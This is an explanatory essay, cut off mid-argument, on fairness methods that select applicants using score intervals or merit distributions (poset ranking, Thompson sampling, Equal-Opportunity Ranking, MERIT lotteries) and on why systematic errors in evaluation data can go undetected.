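# Undetectable Errors and Missing Data: What Uncertainty-Aware Fairness Methods Cannot Correct

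## What unfairness are uncertainty-aware selection methods meant to fix?

Uncertainty-aware selection methods are ways of choosing people, most often job applicants, using ranges or probability distributions of merit instead of single scores. They come from research on fairness in machine learning. Employers and universities commonly rank applicants by a single score that is only partly accurate, and the ranking doesn't show how inaccurate it is. An applicant with 68 points gets an interview and one with 67 does not, without anyone checking whether the test is precise enough to distinguish between them.

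In a 1983 case about civil-service exams, a US federal appeals court said that small score differences reveal very little about candidates' relative merit, and it accepted "banding", in which an employer treats scores within the exam's margin of error as equivalent. Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022) built on that precedent in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*. The title refers to a 2009 Supreme Court ruling against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black and Hispanic candidates had passed. They argued that an employer can stay within the law by building uncertainty into the screening of applicants from the start, and they proposed a way to do it.

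### Merit, scores and two kinds of error

Merit is the quality that a selection should reward, such as future job performance. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) starts from the fact that decision makers never see merit. Employers see grades, test results and recommendation letters, which predict merit imperfectly. A score is the recorded or predicted number used in place of merit.

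Suppose a firm hires junior analysts and defines merit as how well a person would do the job over two years, on a scale from 0 to 100. The firm cannot observe merit in advance, so it sets a timed test. An applicant whose merit is 70 might score 58 on a day when she has slept badly and 81 on a day when the questions happen to suit her. This is random error, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines as the part of measurement error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement. Averaging repeated scores reduces it. If the random error in one sitting has a standard deviation (a typical size) of 16 points, the standard deviation falls to 8 points for the average of four sittings and 4 points for the average of sixteen.

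Now suppose that the test relies on idioms that slow down people who learned English late, and that this lowers the applicant's score by 8 points at every sitting. Her average over many sittings settles at 62 instead of 70. This is systematic error, which recurs in every measurement, so averaging doesn't remove it. JCGM adds that a systematic error may be known or unknown, and that known errors can be corrected. The firm can add the 8 points back if it knows about them, but otherwise it sees an applicant who reliably scores 62.

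Many firms go beyond a test and train a model on the records of earlier employees. The model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, such as the rating a supervisor gave each person after a year. The label is another stand-in for merit. A common check on such a model is calibration within groups. Of the people the model gives a 70 percent chance of a good rating, 70 percent should go on to receive one, and this should hold within each group that matters, such as women and men.

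A score interval is the range assumed to contain a candidate's merit. Salem and colleagues give the example of three candidates for two interviews, who score 82, 68 and 67 on a test accurate to within 3 points. Ranking by score always excludes the third candidate, but the intervals for the last two are 65 to 71 and 64 to 70, so there is a fair chance that the third candidate is better than the second. Uncertainty-aware methods either leave such a pair unranked or choose between them at random.

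Singh and colleagues turn the same intuition into a principle, which they offer as an axiom and do not claim to prove. If the chance that A's merit equals or exceeds B's is ρ, then a fair policy must give A at least a ρ chance of faring no worse than B. Suppose two students have grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The gap is weak evidence that the first student is better, perhaps enough for 55-to-45 odds, but a policy that always ranks the first student higher gives the second no chance of coming out ahead. When candidates differ in expected merit, always choosing the one with the highest is best for the employer. The axiom protects candidates who may well be better but would never be chosen this way.

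### When one group's scores are noisier than another's

When estimates of merit are equally noisy for two groups with the same distribution of merit, the resulting mistakes affect both groups equally. But estimates are often noisier for one group than for another. Recruiters may judge applicants from schools in their own country more accurately than applicants from abroad, and a model trained on few examples of a group tends to make larger errors about its members. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) treats such gaps as widespread and often harmful to minority groups for which data or suitable measures are lacking.

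Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, isolated the effect of unequal noise in a small mathematical model, which they then extended in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. In the extended model each candidate has a true quality W, and the employer sees only an estimate:

Ŵ = W − β + σε

Here ε is a random draw from the standard bell curve, σ sets the size of the noise, and β is a systematic error that lowers the estimate. Both σ and β may differ between groups. To study noise alone, one sets β to zero and gives both groups the same distribution of true quality, so any difference in how they fare comes from σ.

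Emelianov and colleagues compare two employers. One picks the candidates with the highest raw estimates and ignores group membership. The other knows how noisy each group's estimates are and picks the candidates with the highest expected quality given the estimate. For that second employer, expected quality is

μ + [η² / (η² + σ²)] × (Ŵ + β − μ)

where μ is the average quality in the group and η is the standard deviation of true quality. The fraction in square brackets is close to 1 when the noise is small, so the employer takes the estimate nearly at face value. As the noise grows the fraction falls towards 0, and the employer pulls every estimate back towards the average.

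The analyst test can serve as a worked case, with the idioms removed so that no systematic error remains. Let 1,000 domestic and 1,000 foreign applicants compete for 200 jobs. In both groups merit averages 50 with a standard deviation of 12. The noise in the test has a standard deviation of 5 for domestic applicants and 16 for foreign ones, perhaps because the firm built the test around domestic courses. Raw scores then spread out with a standard deviation of 13 in the domestic group and 20 in the foreign group. (Variances add: 12² + 5² = 13², and 12² + 16² = 20².)

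An employer who hires the 200 applicants with the highest raw scores has a cutoff of 71. That is 1.05 standard deviations above average for foreign applicants and 1.62 for domestic applicants, so 14.7 percent of foreign applicants reach it but only 5.3 percent of domestic applicants do. The employer hires 147 foreign and 53 domestic applicants, although the two groups are equally good. This happens because the foreign applicants' scores are noisier, so more of them are very high.

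An employer who ranks by expected merit keeps 85 percent of the distance between a domestic applicant's score and the average, but only 36 percent for a foreign applicant. To be hired, an applicant now needs an expected merit of about 61.6, which takes a score of 64 for a domestic applicant and 82 for a foreign one. The employer hires 147 domestic and 53 foreign applicants, the reverse of the earlier result.

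| Rule | Foreign hires | Domestic hires | Average true merit of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 147 | 53 | 64.3 |
| Highest expected merit | 53 | 147 | 66.6 |
| Top 10 percent of each group | 100 | 100 | 66.0 |

Emelianov and colleagues prove both of these opposite results in general. Suppose the two groups are equal in quality, the scores have no systematic error, and the employer selects fewer than half of the candidates. Selecting by raw score then under-represents the low-noise group, and selecting by expected merit under-represents the high-noise group. Both results reverse when the employer selects more than half. If the analyst firm hired 90 percent of its applicants by raw score, it would take 95 percent of the domestic applicants and 85 percent of the foreign ones, because it would now be rejecting applicants with extremely low scores.

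The group totals understate the gap between equally qualified individuals. Consider two applicants whose true merit is 75, one domestic and one foreign. Under the expected-merit rule, the domestic applicant has a 99 percent chance of being hired and the foreign applicant has a 32 percent chance. Even under the raw-score rule, which hires far more foreign applicants, their chances are 79 percent and 60 percent. The extra foreign hires are mostly people of middling merit whose scores were too high by chance.

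The expected-merit rule can be defended as fair because it uses the evidence correctly and produces the best workforce. It also has the counterpart of calibration, since true merit averages 62 in both groups among the people whom it assigns an expected merit of 62. Emelianov and colleagues nonetheless call the result discrimination, and the economist Edmund Phelps had used the same mechanism in 1972 to explain racial gaps in wages. An employer who follows the rule has done nothing wrong if fairness requires only an accurate reading of the evidence, but has failed the strong foreign applicant if fairness requires similar chances for people of similar merit, even though she is not at fault and nobody is prejudiced.

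The older remedy, equal hiring rates, works fairly well in this setting. Emelianov and colleagues prove that requiring equal rates when selecting by raw score always improves the quality of the people selected, except when the employer selects exactly half, where it changes nothing. They also tested this on the scores of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, treating the real scores as true quality and adding artificial noise. Equal rates raised the quality of small selections by up to about 20 percent when the women's scores were much noisier than the men's, and lowered it by about 2 percent when the noise was similar. Because the noise was artificial, the exercise tests the mathematics on a realistic spread of scores but gives little evidence of how noisy actual exams are.

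Even when two groups are selected at equal rates, the people selected can differ in average true merit. Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that, at a fixed selection rate, scaling up the noise never raises the share of selected people whose true value exceeds any given standard. In the analyst firm, the 100 foreign hires would average 62.6 in true merit and the 100 domestic hires 69.4. A manager who later compared the two groups could easily conclude that foreign applicants are weaker. Lu and Smits warn against a similar inference, because a gap among those selected may come from underlying differences, noise or different thresholds.

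It is harder to establish how much unequal noise matters in real hiring. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 US job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, with randomly assigned names and qualifications. In management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. They explain this with a model in which employers' subjective judgements are noisier for minority applicants, while tests and certificates are equally precise for everyone. In line with that model, two verifiable credentials narrowed the gap by about 4 percentage points in jobs that leave little room for judgement, but gave no such relative benefit in jobs that leave a lot. The experiment did not measure noise, however, so unequal noise is an assumption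 that fits the findings, and employers' beliefs about groups might produce a similar pattern.

Unlike a quota, uncertainty-aware selection accounts for noise when comparing two people. Suppose a foreign applicant scores 75 and a domestic applicant scores 65. Their expected merits are 59.0 and 62.8, so the expected-merit rule always prefers the domestic applicant. Within one standard deviation, though, the foreign applicant's merit ranges from about 49 to 69 and the domestic applicant's from 58 to 67. These ranges overlap heavily, so an interval method would leave the pair unranked. The foreign applicant has a 36 percent chance of being better, so a probabilistic method similar to that of Singh and colleagues would rank that applicant first about 36 percent of the time.

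### The concession of 2022

All of these calculations assume that the employer knows σ and β. The formula for expected merit first adds β back, and the width of every interval depends on σ. If the idioms return to the test and lower each foreign applicant's score by 8 points, an employer who has not noticed will centre every foreign applicant's interval too low. The hiring figures may not reveal the problem. With an 8-point penalty, ranking by raw score would hire the two groups at equal rates when the firm takes about 13 percent of applicants, because the extra noise moves as many foreign applicants above the cutoff as the penalty moves below it.

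Salem and colleagues recognized a limit of this kind. Their poset (partially ordered set) approach compares candidates by score intervals and leaves a pair unranked when the intervals overlap. They ask employers to search past hiring data for group-wide biases and adjust the intervals for any they find. In their conclusion, however, they concede that the approach "cannot discount for undetectable errors or modeling errors due to missing data", where "discount for" means "allow for". They give this limit one sentence and define neither kind of error.

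An error is undetectable, in the sense used here, if the available data look exactly as they would in some situation without the error, so no analysis of those data can reveal it. A more careful analyst could find an error that was merely hard to notice. Whether an error is undetectable depends on which data are available. The 8-point penalty might be undetectable from test marks alone but obvious to anyone who also had the applicants' results on a version of the test without idioms.

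Read broadly, modelling errors due to missing data are any errors in a model's scores that arise because inputs or outcomes are absent from the data. An input may be missing for everyone or only for some applicants. In their appendix, Salem and colleagues note that predictions can suffer when a highly informative or causal variable is absent, and that this kind of error does not shrink as the training data grow. They suggest a minimum interval length for all candidates to try to account for it. Outcomes may be missing too, because a firm learns how its employees perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Salem and colleagues touch on this in a footnote, where they observe that a candidate's true ability is never really known, "especially for candidates who are not hired".

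An employer can follow the poset approach exactly, measure every uncertainty that the records reveal, and still face both kinds of error. The concession leaves open how much unfairness these errors can cause and whether anything outside the records could expose it.

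## How do these methods turn uncertainty into a selection?

An employer who accepts that scores are uncertain still has to decide whom to interview. Researchers have proposed comparing intervals, ranking people by random draws from a probability distribution, balancing the review of different groups, or holding a lottery among candidates whom the evidence cannot distinguish. Each method assumes some of its inputs are correct, and which inputs those are varies by method.

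### The poset approach

A partial order ranks some pairs of candidates and leaves others unranked. Suppose one candidate has industry experience, another has an MBA, and a third has both. The third ranks above the other two, but there may be no good reason to rank experience above an MBA, or an MBA above experience. Salem and colleagues apply this idea to score intervals, ranking candidate A above candidate B only if A's whole interval lies above B's.

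In one example, Trisha's interval runs from 92 to 95, Adam's from 85 to 87 and Max's from 80 to 90. Max is nonbinary, and Max's interval is wide because the training data contained few nonbinary people. Trisha ranks above both Adam and Max. Adam and Max are not ranked relative to each other, although the midpoint of Adam's interval is one point higher.

The employer first takes the undominated candidates, those whom no other candidate outranks, and chooses among them at random if there are more of them than places. In the earlier example with scores of 82, 68 and 67, the candidate with 82 gets the first of the two interviews and a coin toss decides the second, so the candidate with 67 now has a 50 percent chance.

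Two applicants can be unranked without being tied. If three applicants score 74, 70 and 66, again accurate to within 3 points, their intervals are 71 to 77, 67 to 73 and 63 to 69. The middle interval overlaps both of the others, but the top applicant still ranks above the bottom one. An employer with one place to fill would choose at random between the applicants who scored 74 and 70. Salem and colleagues add that the banding US courts have accepted uses ranges of equal width, centred on the original scores. Their approach drops both restrictions, so an interval can be wider for one group than another, and its centre can move to correct a known bias.

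The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the employer builds the intervals. The appendix to the paper describes three ways.

An employer can use shorter intervals when there is more training data. If merit depends linearly on a candidate's features, the error in a model's predictions falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the training data. Salem and colleagues suggest applying this to each group separately. If the analyst firm has records of 400 domestic employees and 25 foreign ones, the foreign intervals should be four times as long, because √400 is four times √25. An employer who prefers not to use nationality or gender can group similar applicants with a clustering algorithm and set the lengths by the size of each cluster.

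Alternatively, the employer can compare the model's past predictions with the scores that people in each group really earned. Salem and Gupta did this with the Aspiring Minds dataset, which covers job seekers in computer science. Men and women in the data had similar distributions of test scores, but a regression model gave women scores 16.95 points lower than men who were alike in every other recorded respect. The correction rescales each group's predictions so that they have the same average and spread as that group's true scores:

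adjusted score = μ_true + (σ_true / σ_pred) × (prediction − μ_pred)

Here μ_true and σ_true are the average and standard deviation of the group's true scores, and μ_pred and σ_pred are those of its predicted scores. The employer then calculates the standard deviation of the errors that remain after the adjustment. The interval extends λ of these standard deviations on either side of the adjusted score, and the employer chooses λ. A larger λ makes the interval more likely to contain the true score but leaves more pairs unranked.

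When people do the scoring, the intervals can come from disagreement between them. Several interviewers rate each applicant independently, and the interval runs from the lowest rating to the highest, or covers only the middle half of the ratings. If the intervals are too wide to rank many applicants, the committee keeps discussing the applicants until the intervals narrow.

Salem and colleagues acknowledge that these constructions can lead to different decisions, and that a court might have to decide which of two such constructions is more valid. Suppose that at the analyst firm, where the test is noisier for foreign applicants, a foreign applicant scores 75 and a domestic applicant scores 80. With intervals of one standard deviation around expected merit, the foreign applicant's interval runs from 49 to 69 and the domestic applicant's from 71 to 80, so the domestic applicant ranks higher.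 With the rescaling formula and λ set to 1, the intervals are 54 to 76 and 73 to 82, which overlap, so the pair stays unranked. Both calculations use the same scores and the same correct noise figures.

Wider intervals for a group do not always help that group. In simulated examples, Salem and colleagues show that replacing raw scores with intervals sometimes brings in more candidates from the lower-scoring group and sometimes more from the higher-scoring one. They regard this as a legal advantage because it means the approach isn't a quota. They also warn that a cautious hiring committee might read a wide interval as a sign of risk and reject the people the interval should protect.

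Salem and Gupta had earlier used posets for a harder problem, known as the secretary problem, in which applicants arrive one at a time and the employer must accept or reject each on the spot. If scores are reliable and applicants arrive in random order, a well-known rule is to reject the first 37 percent and then hire the first applicant who scores higher than everyone before. This hires the best applicant about 37 percent of the time. The rule can fail if scores are biased. If everyone in one group scores 30 points too low, the best applicant may belong to that group and have almost no chance of being hired.

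Salem and Gupta studied a case where scores rank people correctly within each group but not across groups. An employer can still pick one of two groups by a coin toss and apply the 37 percent rule within it. The chosen group includes the best applicant half of the time, so the employer has about an 18 percent chance of hiring that person, however large the bias between the groups. This is half the chance the rule gives when scores can be compared across groups. The guarantee fails if the scores rank people wrongly within a group.

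Similarly, when the poset approach ranks one candidate above another, the ranking is certain to be right only if each candidate's interval contains their true merit. The 1/√n rule covers the error from having few examples, and assumes that the model would be right with enough of them. The rescaling formula assumes that the recorded "true scores" are accurate. In the Aspiring Minds case, these were test scores, which Salem and Gupta took as a measure of employability. Intervals built from interviewers' ratings assume that the interviewers do not all make the same mistake.

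### Random draws from a merit distribution

The coin toss between the candidates with 68 and 67 ignores that the candidate with 68 is more likely to be better. If every error from −3 to +3 points is equally likely, the candidate with 67 has a 35 percent chance of being better. The axiom of Singh and colleagues would therefore give that candidate a 35 percent chance of the interview, compared with 50 percent under the poset approach and zero under a ranking by score.

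To apply the axiom, an employer needs a full probability distribution of merit. The employer uses evidence such as grades and references to work out how likely each possible combination of merits is for the whole pool. Merits can be linked in this distribution. For example, if several students took the same class and the teacher graded generously, all of their grades overstate their merit.

Singh and colleagues extend the axiom from pairs to whole rankings with a condition called φ-fairness, where φ (phi) is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is φ-fair if, for every candidate x and every position k,

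P(the policy ranks x in the top k) ≥ φ × P(x is truly among the best k)

The policy is completely fair in this sense when φ = 1 and unconstrained when φ = 0. Suppose three candidates compete for one job, and their chances of being the best are 50, 30 and 20 percent. With φ = 1, the employer must hire them with exactly those chances. With φ = 0.5, their chances of being hired must be at least 25, 15 and 10 percent. The employer can assign the remaining 50 percent freely, and would give all of it to the candidate with the highest expected merit. If that is the first candidate, the chances of being hired become 75, 15 and 10 percent.

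Thompson sampling is a simple way to reach φ = 1. It draws one possible merit for each candidate from the distribution and ranks the candidates by those merits. For the foreign applicant with an expected merit of 59.0 and the domestic applicant with 62.8, one draw might give merits of 66 and 61, which puts the foreign applicant first, and another might give 55 and 64, which puts the domestic applicant first. Over many draws, each candidate lands in each position as often as the distribution implies they belong there.

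Employers who want a compromise can use Thompson sampling some of the time and rank by expected merit the rest. Singh and colleagues show that this can waste value. In their example, three candidates compete for two equally important places. The first candidate is known to have a merit of 1, and each of the other two has a merit of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The employer does best by always choosing the first candidate and tossing a coin between the other two. This policy already satisfies φ-fairness with φ = 6/7, so an employer required to meet that level loses no value by doing so. Mixing in Thompson sampling would sometimes leave out the first candidate unnecessarily. Singh and colleagues therefore use linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find the most valuable policy for any required φ.

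Full fairness can greatly reduce the merit of the candidates selected when the evidence about one group is poor. Singh and colleagues imagine a job portal that recommends one candidate. One majority candidate is known to have a merit of 1. One member of a minority group has a slightly higher merit and the rest have none, but the data don't show which member it is. If the minority group has 20 members, a fully fair portal must recommend each of them 5 percent of the time and never recommend the majority candidate. The average merit of its recommendations falls from 1 to about 0.05. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the portal's operator now has a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates. An operator that only maximised merit would gain almost nothing from doing so. But the incentive only helps if better information is available at a reasonable cost, and until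 then the employer mostly hires people who cannot do the job.

The axiom also depends only on who is better, not on how much better they are. If one researcher will certainly produce work of merit 1 and another has a 1 percent chance of producing work of merit 1,000, a fully fair funder can choose the second researcher only 1 percent of the time, even though that researcher's expected merit is 10. Singh and colleagues reply that a funder that wants to take such risks should change its definition of merit, for example to the probability of a major breakthrough.

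A random ranking is easier to accept when the same choice recurs. An online shop can show two similar products in random order thousands of times, so both get about the same exposure. When two equally good applicants compete for one job, a coin toss gives them equal chances, but only one gets the job. Outsiders also can't easily verify that an employer made a single decision at random.

Singh and colleagues tested their approach on repeated choices by building a system that recommended papers to people attending KDD 2020, a data-mining conference. Half of the attendees who used it received rankings modified to be fairer to the papers, and the researchers compared how much the two halves engaged with the recommendations. From this test and a simulation with film ratings, they concluded that a high level of fairness made rankings only slightly less useful to users. That evidence is useful,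 but a poor hire can harm a firm far more than a poor paper recommendation, which wastes a few minutes, harms an attendee. Engagement also can't show whether the merit distribution was accurate, and the rankings are fair to the papers only if it was.

Singh and colleagues take that distribution as given, assuming that someone has inferred it using best practices and, ideally, that others can inspect it. They accept that if the distribution is biased against a group, a policy that is fair according to the distribution will be unfair to that group. They think disputes about such bias should focus on the distribution. For example, an admissions officer who believes that tutoring inflates rich applicants' scores should include that assumption in the distribution instead of quietly subtracting points. Critics can then see and challenge the officer's judgement, though it may still be wrong.

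### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

Thompson sampling does not account for groups. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Richa Rastogi and Thorsten Joachims propose a method that does, called Equal-Opportunity Ranking (EOR). In their setting, a model only ranks the applications, and people read them in that order and make the final decisions. Each applicant is either qualified or not, and the model estimates the probability that a reader will find the applicant qualified.

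Their main example is a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants from the majority group. A model gives 1,000 of them a 90 percent chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1 percent chance. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them a 10 percent chance. These probabilities can be perfectly calibrated within both groups. They imply that about 200 minority applicants are qualified but don't identify which ones. If staff read the applications in order of probability, they fill all 500 places from the majority group before they read any minority applications.

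EOR requires that, however far down the list the staff have read, they have covered the same fraction of the qualified applicants in each group. For groups A and B and every position k:

(expected number of qualified applicants from A in the top k) / (expected number of qualified applicants in A) = (expected number of qualified applicants from B in the top k) / (expected number of qualified applicants in B)

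The expected number of qualified applicants is the sum of the individual probabilities. In the example it is 990 for the majority group (900 from the strong candidates and 90 from the rest) and 200 for the minority group. To fill 500 places from these 1,190 people, the college must admit 42 percent of the qualified applicants in each group, or 416 from the majority and 84 from the minority.

The next table works out the cost in reading time, assuming that staff admit every qualified applicant they find and stop at 500.

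| Order of reading | Applications read | Majority applicants admitted | Minority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 556 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 652 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,303 | 416 | 84 |
| Random order | 5,042 | 416 | 84 |

EOR gives each group the same result as reading in random order, with about a quarter of the work. Rastogi and Joachims justify EOR by this comparison with a lottery, which many people accept as a fair way to allocate scarce places. Reading in proportion to group size helps the minority much less, because it picks about 540 strong majority candidates for every 110 minority candidates whom the model can barely tell apart.

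The ranking algorithm sorts each group by probability and then builds a single list one place at a time. At each step, it compares the top remaining candidate from each group and adds the one who keeps the two fractions closest together. Suppose both groups contain 4 qualified people in expectation, and the top candidates have probabilities of 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Adding A's candidate first would open a gap of 0.9/4, or 22.5 percentage points. Adding B's candidate opens a gap of only 15 points, so B's candidate goes first. A's candidate follows and reduces the gap to 7.5 points. Rastogi and Joachims prove that the gap always stays below a limit they can calculate in advance. In the college example, the limit is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

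Unlike Thompson sampling, EOR produces one fixed list. This matters when a decision is made only once, because a random ranking that is fair on average can still treat a group badly in a single draw. In simulations where the model was very uncertain about one of two groups, Rastogi and Joachims added up the gap between the groups over all positions in the list. The total was 1.1 for EOR, 11.8 for Thompson sampling and 15.4 for ranking by probability. They also measured how much better than random each ranking was at finding qualified people early. EOR scored 10.4, Thompson sampling 7.7 and ranking by probability 12.1. EOR was bound to do well on fairness because its algorithm minimises that gap. The results for finding qualified people are more informative, and they suggest that EOR does moderately worse than ranking by probability.

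Rastogi and Joachims also tested EOR on 2018 US census records for about 22,000 people from Alabama and 103,000 from New York. They treated earning more than $50,000 as being qualified, and a model estimated each person's chance of earning that much. EOR kept the gap between racial groups close to zero, as measured by people's recorded incomes. This shows that the method can work with probabilities that a model has learned from data, at least when the recorded outcome is the one that matters and is available for everyone.

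EOR does not improve fairness within a group. In the college example, staff would read about 840 of the 2,000 minority applications. The model cannot distinguish between the minority applicants, so which 840 they read would depend on chance or some arbitrary feature of the list. But reading those applications would produce new data about a group about which the model had little information, which could make later models more accurate.

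The method relies on calibration within groups. It computes the expected number of qualified applicants in a group by summing the model's probabilities, so the fractions are right only if those probabilities are right on average for that group. Rastogi and Joachims assume that a reader who opens an application always judges correctly whether the applicant is qualified, and they do not model reader bias. They also assume that each applicant belongs to one group on a single characteristic, such as race, and leave combinations of characteristics for later work.

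### Lotteries among overlapping intervals

New Zealand's Health Research Council began awarding some grants partly by lottery in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Most funders that use lotteries set a minimum standard and draw at random from all the proposals that meet it, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025). One drawback is that a proposal can lose to a clearly worse one if both meet the standard.

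The Swiss foundation's rule avoids most such cases by using intervals. Its statisticians assume that every proposal has a true quality and that each reviewer's score equals this quality plus the reviewer's usual strictness or leniency and some random noise. They use the scores to calculate a best estimate and an interval for each proposal. If there is money for k proposals, the foundation draws a funding line at the k-th highest estimate. It funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line and rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it. Proposals whose intervals cross the line enter an equal-chance lottery for the remaining grants.

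The lottery may affect few applicants. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the rule to 353 Swiss proposals from 2020, it funded about 99 outright and entered about 13 in the lottery for 7 grants.

The Swiss foundation reasons that intervals show how uncertain the ranking is, and that a lottery takes this uncertainty into account. Goldberg and colleagues prove that this argument fails if the funder fully trusts its probability model and wants the best expected result. Once the reviews are in, the model assigns an expected value to each of the finitely many possible selections, so at least one has the highest. A lottery picks between selections at random, so its expected value is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the highest among them. The funder therefore does at least as well by choosing the selection with the highest expected value. In the analyst firm, a coin toss between applicants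 with expected merits of 62.8 and 59.0 yields 60.9 on average, while choosing the first applicant yields 62.8.

A funder who holds a lottery must therefore have some other reason for it. One possible reason is the axiom of Singh and colleagues, which concerns the chance each candidate deserves, something not included in the value of a final selection. Another, offered by Goldberg and colleagues, is that the funder may not trust any probability model. They point out that models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice, and that funders usually have no record of true quality to check them against. Such a funder may be willing to say that a proposal's quality lies between 60 and 80, but not how likely each value is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk.

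Their method for this situation is MERIT, short for Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k. It starts from the same partial order as the poset approach, in which one proposal ranks above another only if their intervals do not overlap. Any complete ranking that agrees with this partial order could be the true one. MERIT sets each proposal's chance of funding to maximise the expected number of true top-k proposals selected under the least favourable of these rankings.

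In the earlier example, candidates with scores of 82, 68 and 67 compete for two interviews. The candidate with 82 is in the top two under every possible ranking, so that candidate is certain to get an interview. Either of the others could be second best. If the employer gave the candidate with 68 a 65 percent chance of the remaining interview and the candidate with 67 a 35 percent chance, the worst case would be that the candidate with 67 is better, which would leave only a 35 percent chance of choosing correctly. Equal chances raise this worst-case probability to 50 percent, so MERIT uses a coin toss, as the poset approach does.

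Thousands of proposals have far too many possible rankings to check one by one. MERIT starts with a rough chance of funding for each proposal, then searches for rankings under which those chances perform worse than expected. It adjusts the chances to allow for these rankings and repeats the search until it finds no more. A final step ensures that a proposal never wins funding while one that ranks above it loses. Goldberg and colleagues ran MERIT on more than 11,000 conference papers in under five minutes on a laptop.

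MERIT and the Swiss rule can treat the same applicants differently. Suppose two applicants compete for one place. The first applicant's merit could lie between 0 and 100, with a best estimate of 50, and the second's between 10 and 20, with a best estimate of 15. The Swiss rule draws its line at 50 and gives the place to the first applicant, because the second applicant's interval lies below the line. If the second applicant's interval is 80 to 90 instead, the line moves to 85, both intervals reach it, and the rule holds a lottery. The Swiss rule thus rejects the second applicant outright when the evidence favours the first, but gives the first applicant a chance in the lottery when the evidence favours the second. MERIT holds a lottery in both cases because the intervals overlap, which is consistent but ignores the best estimates completely.

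Oddly, under both rules a larger budget can reduce a proposal's chance of funding. For example, four proposals might have intervals of 80 to 90, 60 to 82, 55 to 70 and 55 to 70. With one grant, either of the first two could be the best, so each has a 50 percent chance. With two grants, the first proposal is certain to be among the best two, but any of the other three could join it, so the second proposal's chance falls to 33 percent. When Goldberg and colleagues raised the number of grants from 89 to 90 in the 2020 Swiss data, some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule fell from 75 to 52 percent. They prove that no method can always achieve the best worst case and also avoid this problem.

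Goldberg and colleagues compared the methods in simulations and on review data from the Swiss foundation and two machine-learning conferences. When reviewers behaved as the Swiss model assumes, MERIT found about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss rule did. In the worst case allowed by the intervals, MERIT's share of the best proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher. MERIT is designed to maximise worst-case performance, so this lead was expected. Nobody knows the true quality of the real proposals, so the comparison can't show which method selected better research.

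The Swiss rule requires a correct model of how reviewers err, including the assumption that a strict reviewer is equally strict with everyone. MERIT needs no such model once it has the intervals, and Goldberg and colleagues list several possible sources for them. A funder could run several plausible models and use the range of their estimates, vary the weights on criteria such as originality and practical benefit, or widen the intervals to allow for prejudices measured in earlier experiments.

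MERIT treats the intervals as hard limits, whatever their source. If one proposal's interval lies entirely above another's, MERIT rules out that the lower proposal is better. Goldberg and colleagues simulated the Swiss procedure with 50 percent intervals, which miss the true value half the time even when the model is right. If two proposals have independent, equally uncertain estimates that follow a bell curve, and their 50 percent intervals just fail to overlap, the lower proposal still has about a 17 percent chance of being the better one.

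## Why can some errors in evaluation data not be detected?

An employer who suspects that an applicant had a bad day can test the applicant again. But a second test won't correct an error that recurs every time, and it may not even reveal it. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the kind available would determine its value. When applicants take a test more than once, the typical size of the random error is identified, but the systematic error is not, no matter how many people take the test or how carefully an analyst studies their scores.

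### What repeated testing can measure

A person's score is the sum of three parts:

score = merit + persistent error + random error

Here the persistent error is the systematic error in that person's scores.

The applicant for the analyst job whose merit was 70 scored 58 on a bad day and 81 on a good one, so her random errors were −12 and +11. If the idioms in the test also cost her 8 points each time, she scores 50 and 73 instead. The two scores are 23 points apart in both cases, because subtraction removes whatever the two sittings have in common:

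first score − second score = first random error − second random error

Subtracting one of an applicant's two test scores from the other cancels both her merit and the persistent error. If many applicants sit the test twice, the firm can use these differences to estimate the random error. When that error has a standard deviation of 16 points, the differences have a standard deviation of 16 × √2, or about 22.6, and dividing by √2 recovers the 16. The result is the same whether the test's idioms lower foreign applicants' scores by 8 points, 20 points or not at all. Averaging an applicant's scores doesn't reveal the persistent error either, because an average of 62 fits a merit of 62 with no persistent error just as well as a merit of 70 with an error of −8.

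Persistent errors can make a test look more reliable. Test developers often judge reliability by the correlation between two sittings, which is the share of the variance in scores that recurs. For the foreign applicants, merit has a standard deviation of 12 and random error has a standard deviation of 16, so the correlation is 144 / (144 + 256), or 0.36. Suppose the idioms hurt some applicants much more than others, so that the persistent error has a standard deviation of 9 and is unrelated to merit. The recurring variance grows to 144 + 81 = 225, and the correlation rises to 0.47, even though the scores now track merit less closely.

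### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose group A averages 70 on a test and group B averages 65. In world one, the test is fair, and average merit is 5 points lower in group B. In world two, both groups have an average merit of 70, but everyone in group B scores 5 points below their merit.

These worlds produce identical data. If we lower the merit of everyone in group B of world two by 5 points and set their persistent errors to zero, world two becomes world one. Each person's merit and persistent error still add up to the same number, so their score at every sitting stays the same. If merit has a standard deviation of 10 in each group and the random error one of 5, group B's scores average 65 with a standard deviation of 11.2 in both worlds, and two sittings correlate at 0.8 in both. Any other statistic computed from the scores will also have the same distribution in both worlds, and so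 will the predictions of any model trained on them.

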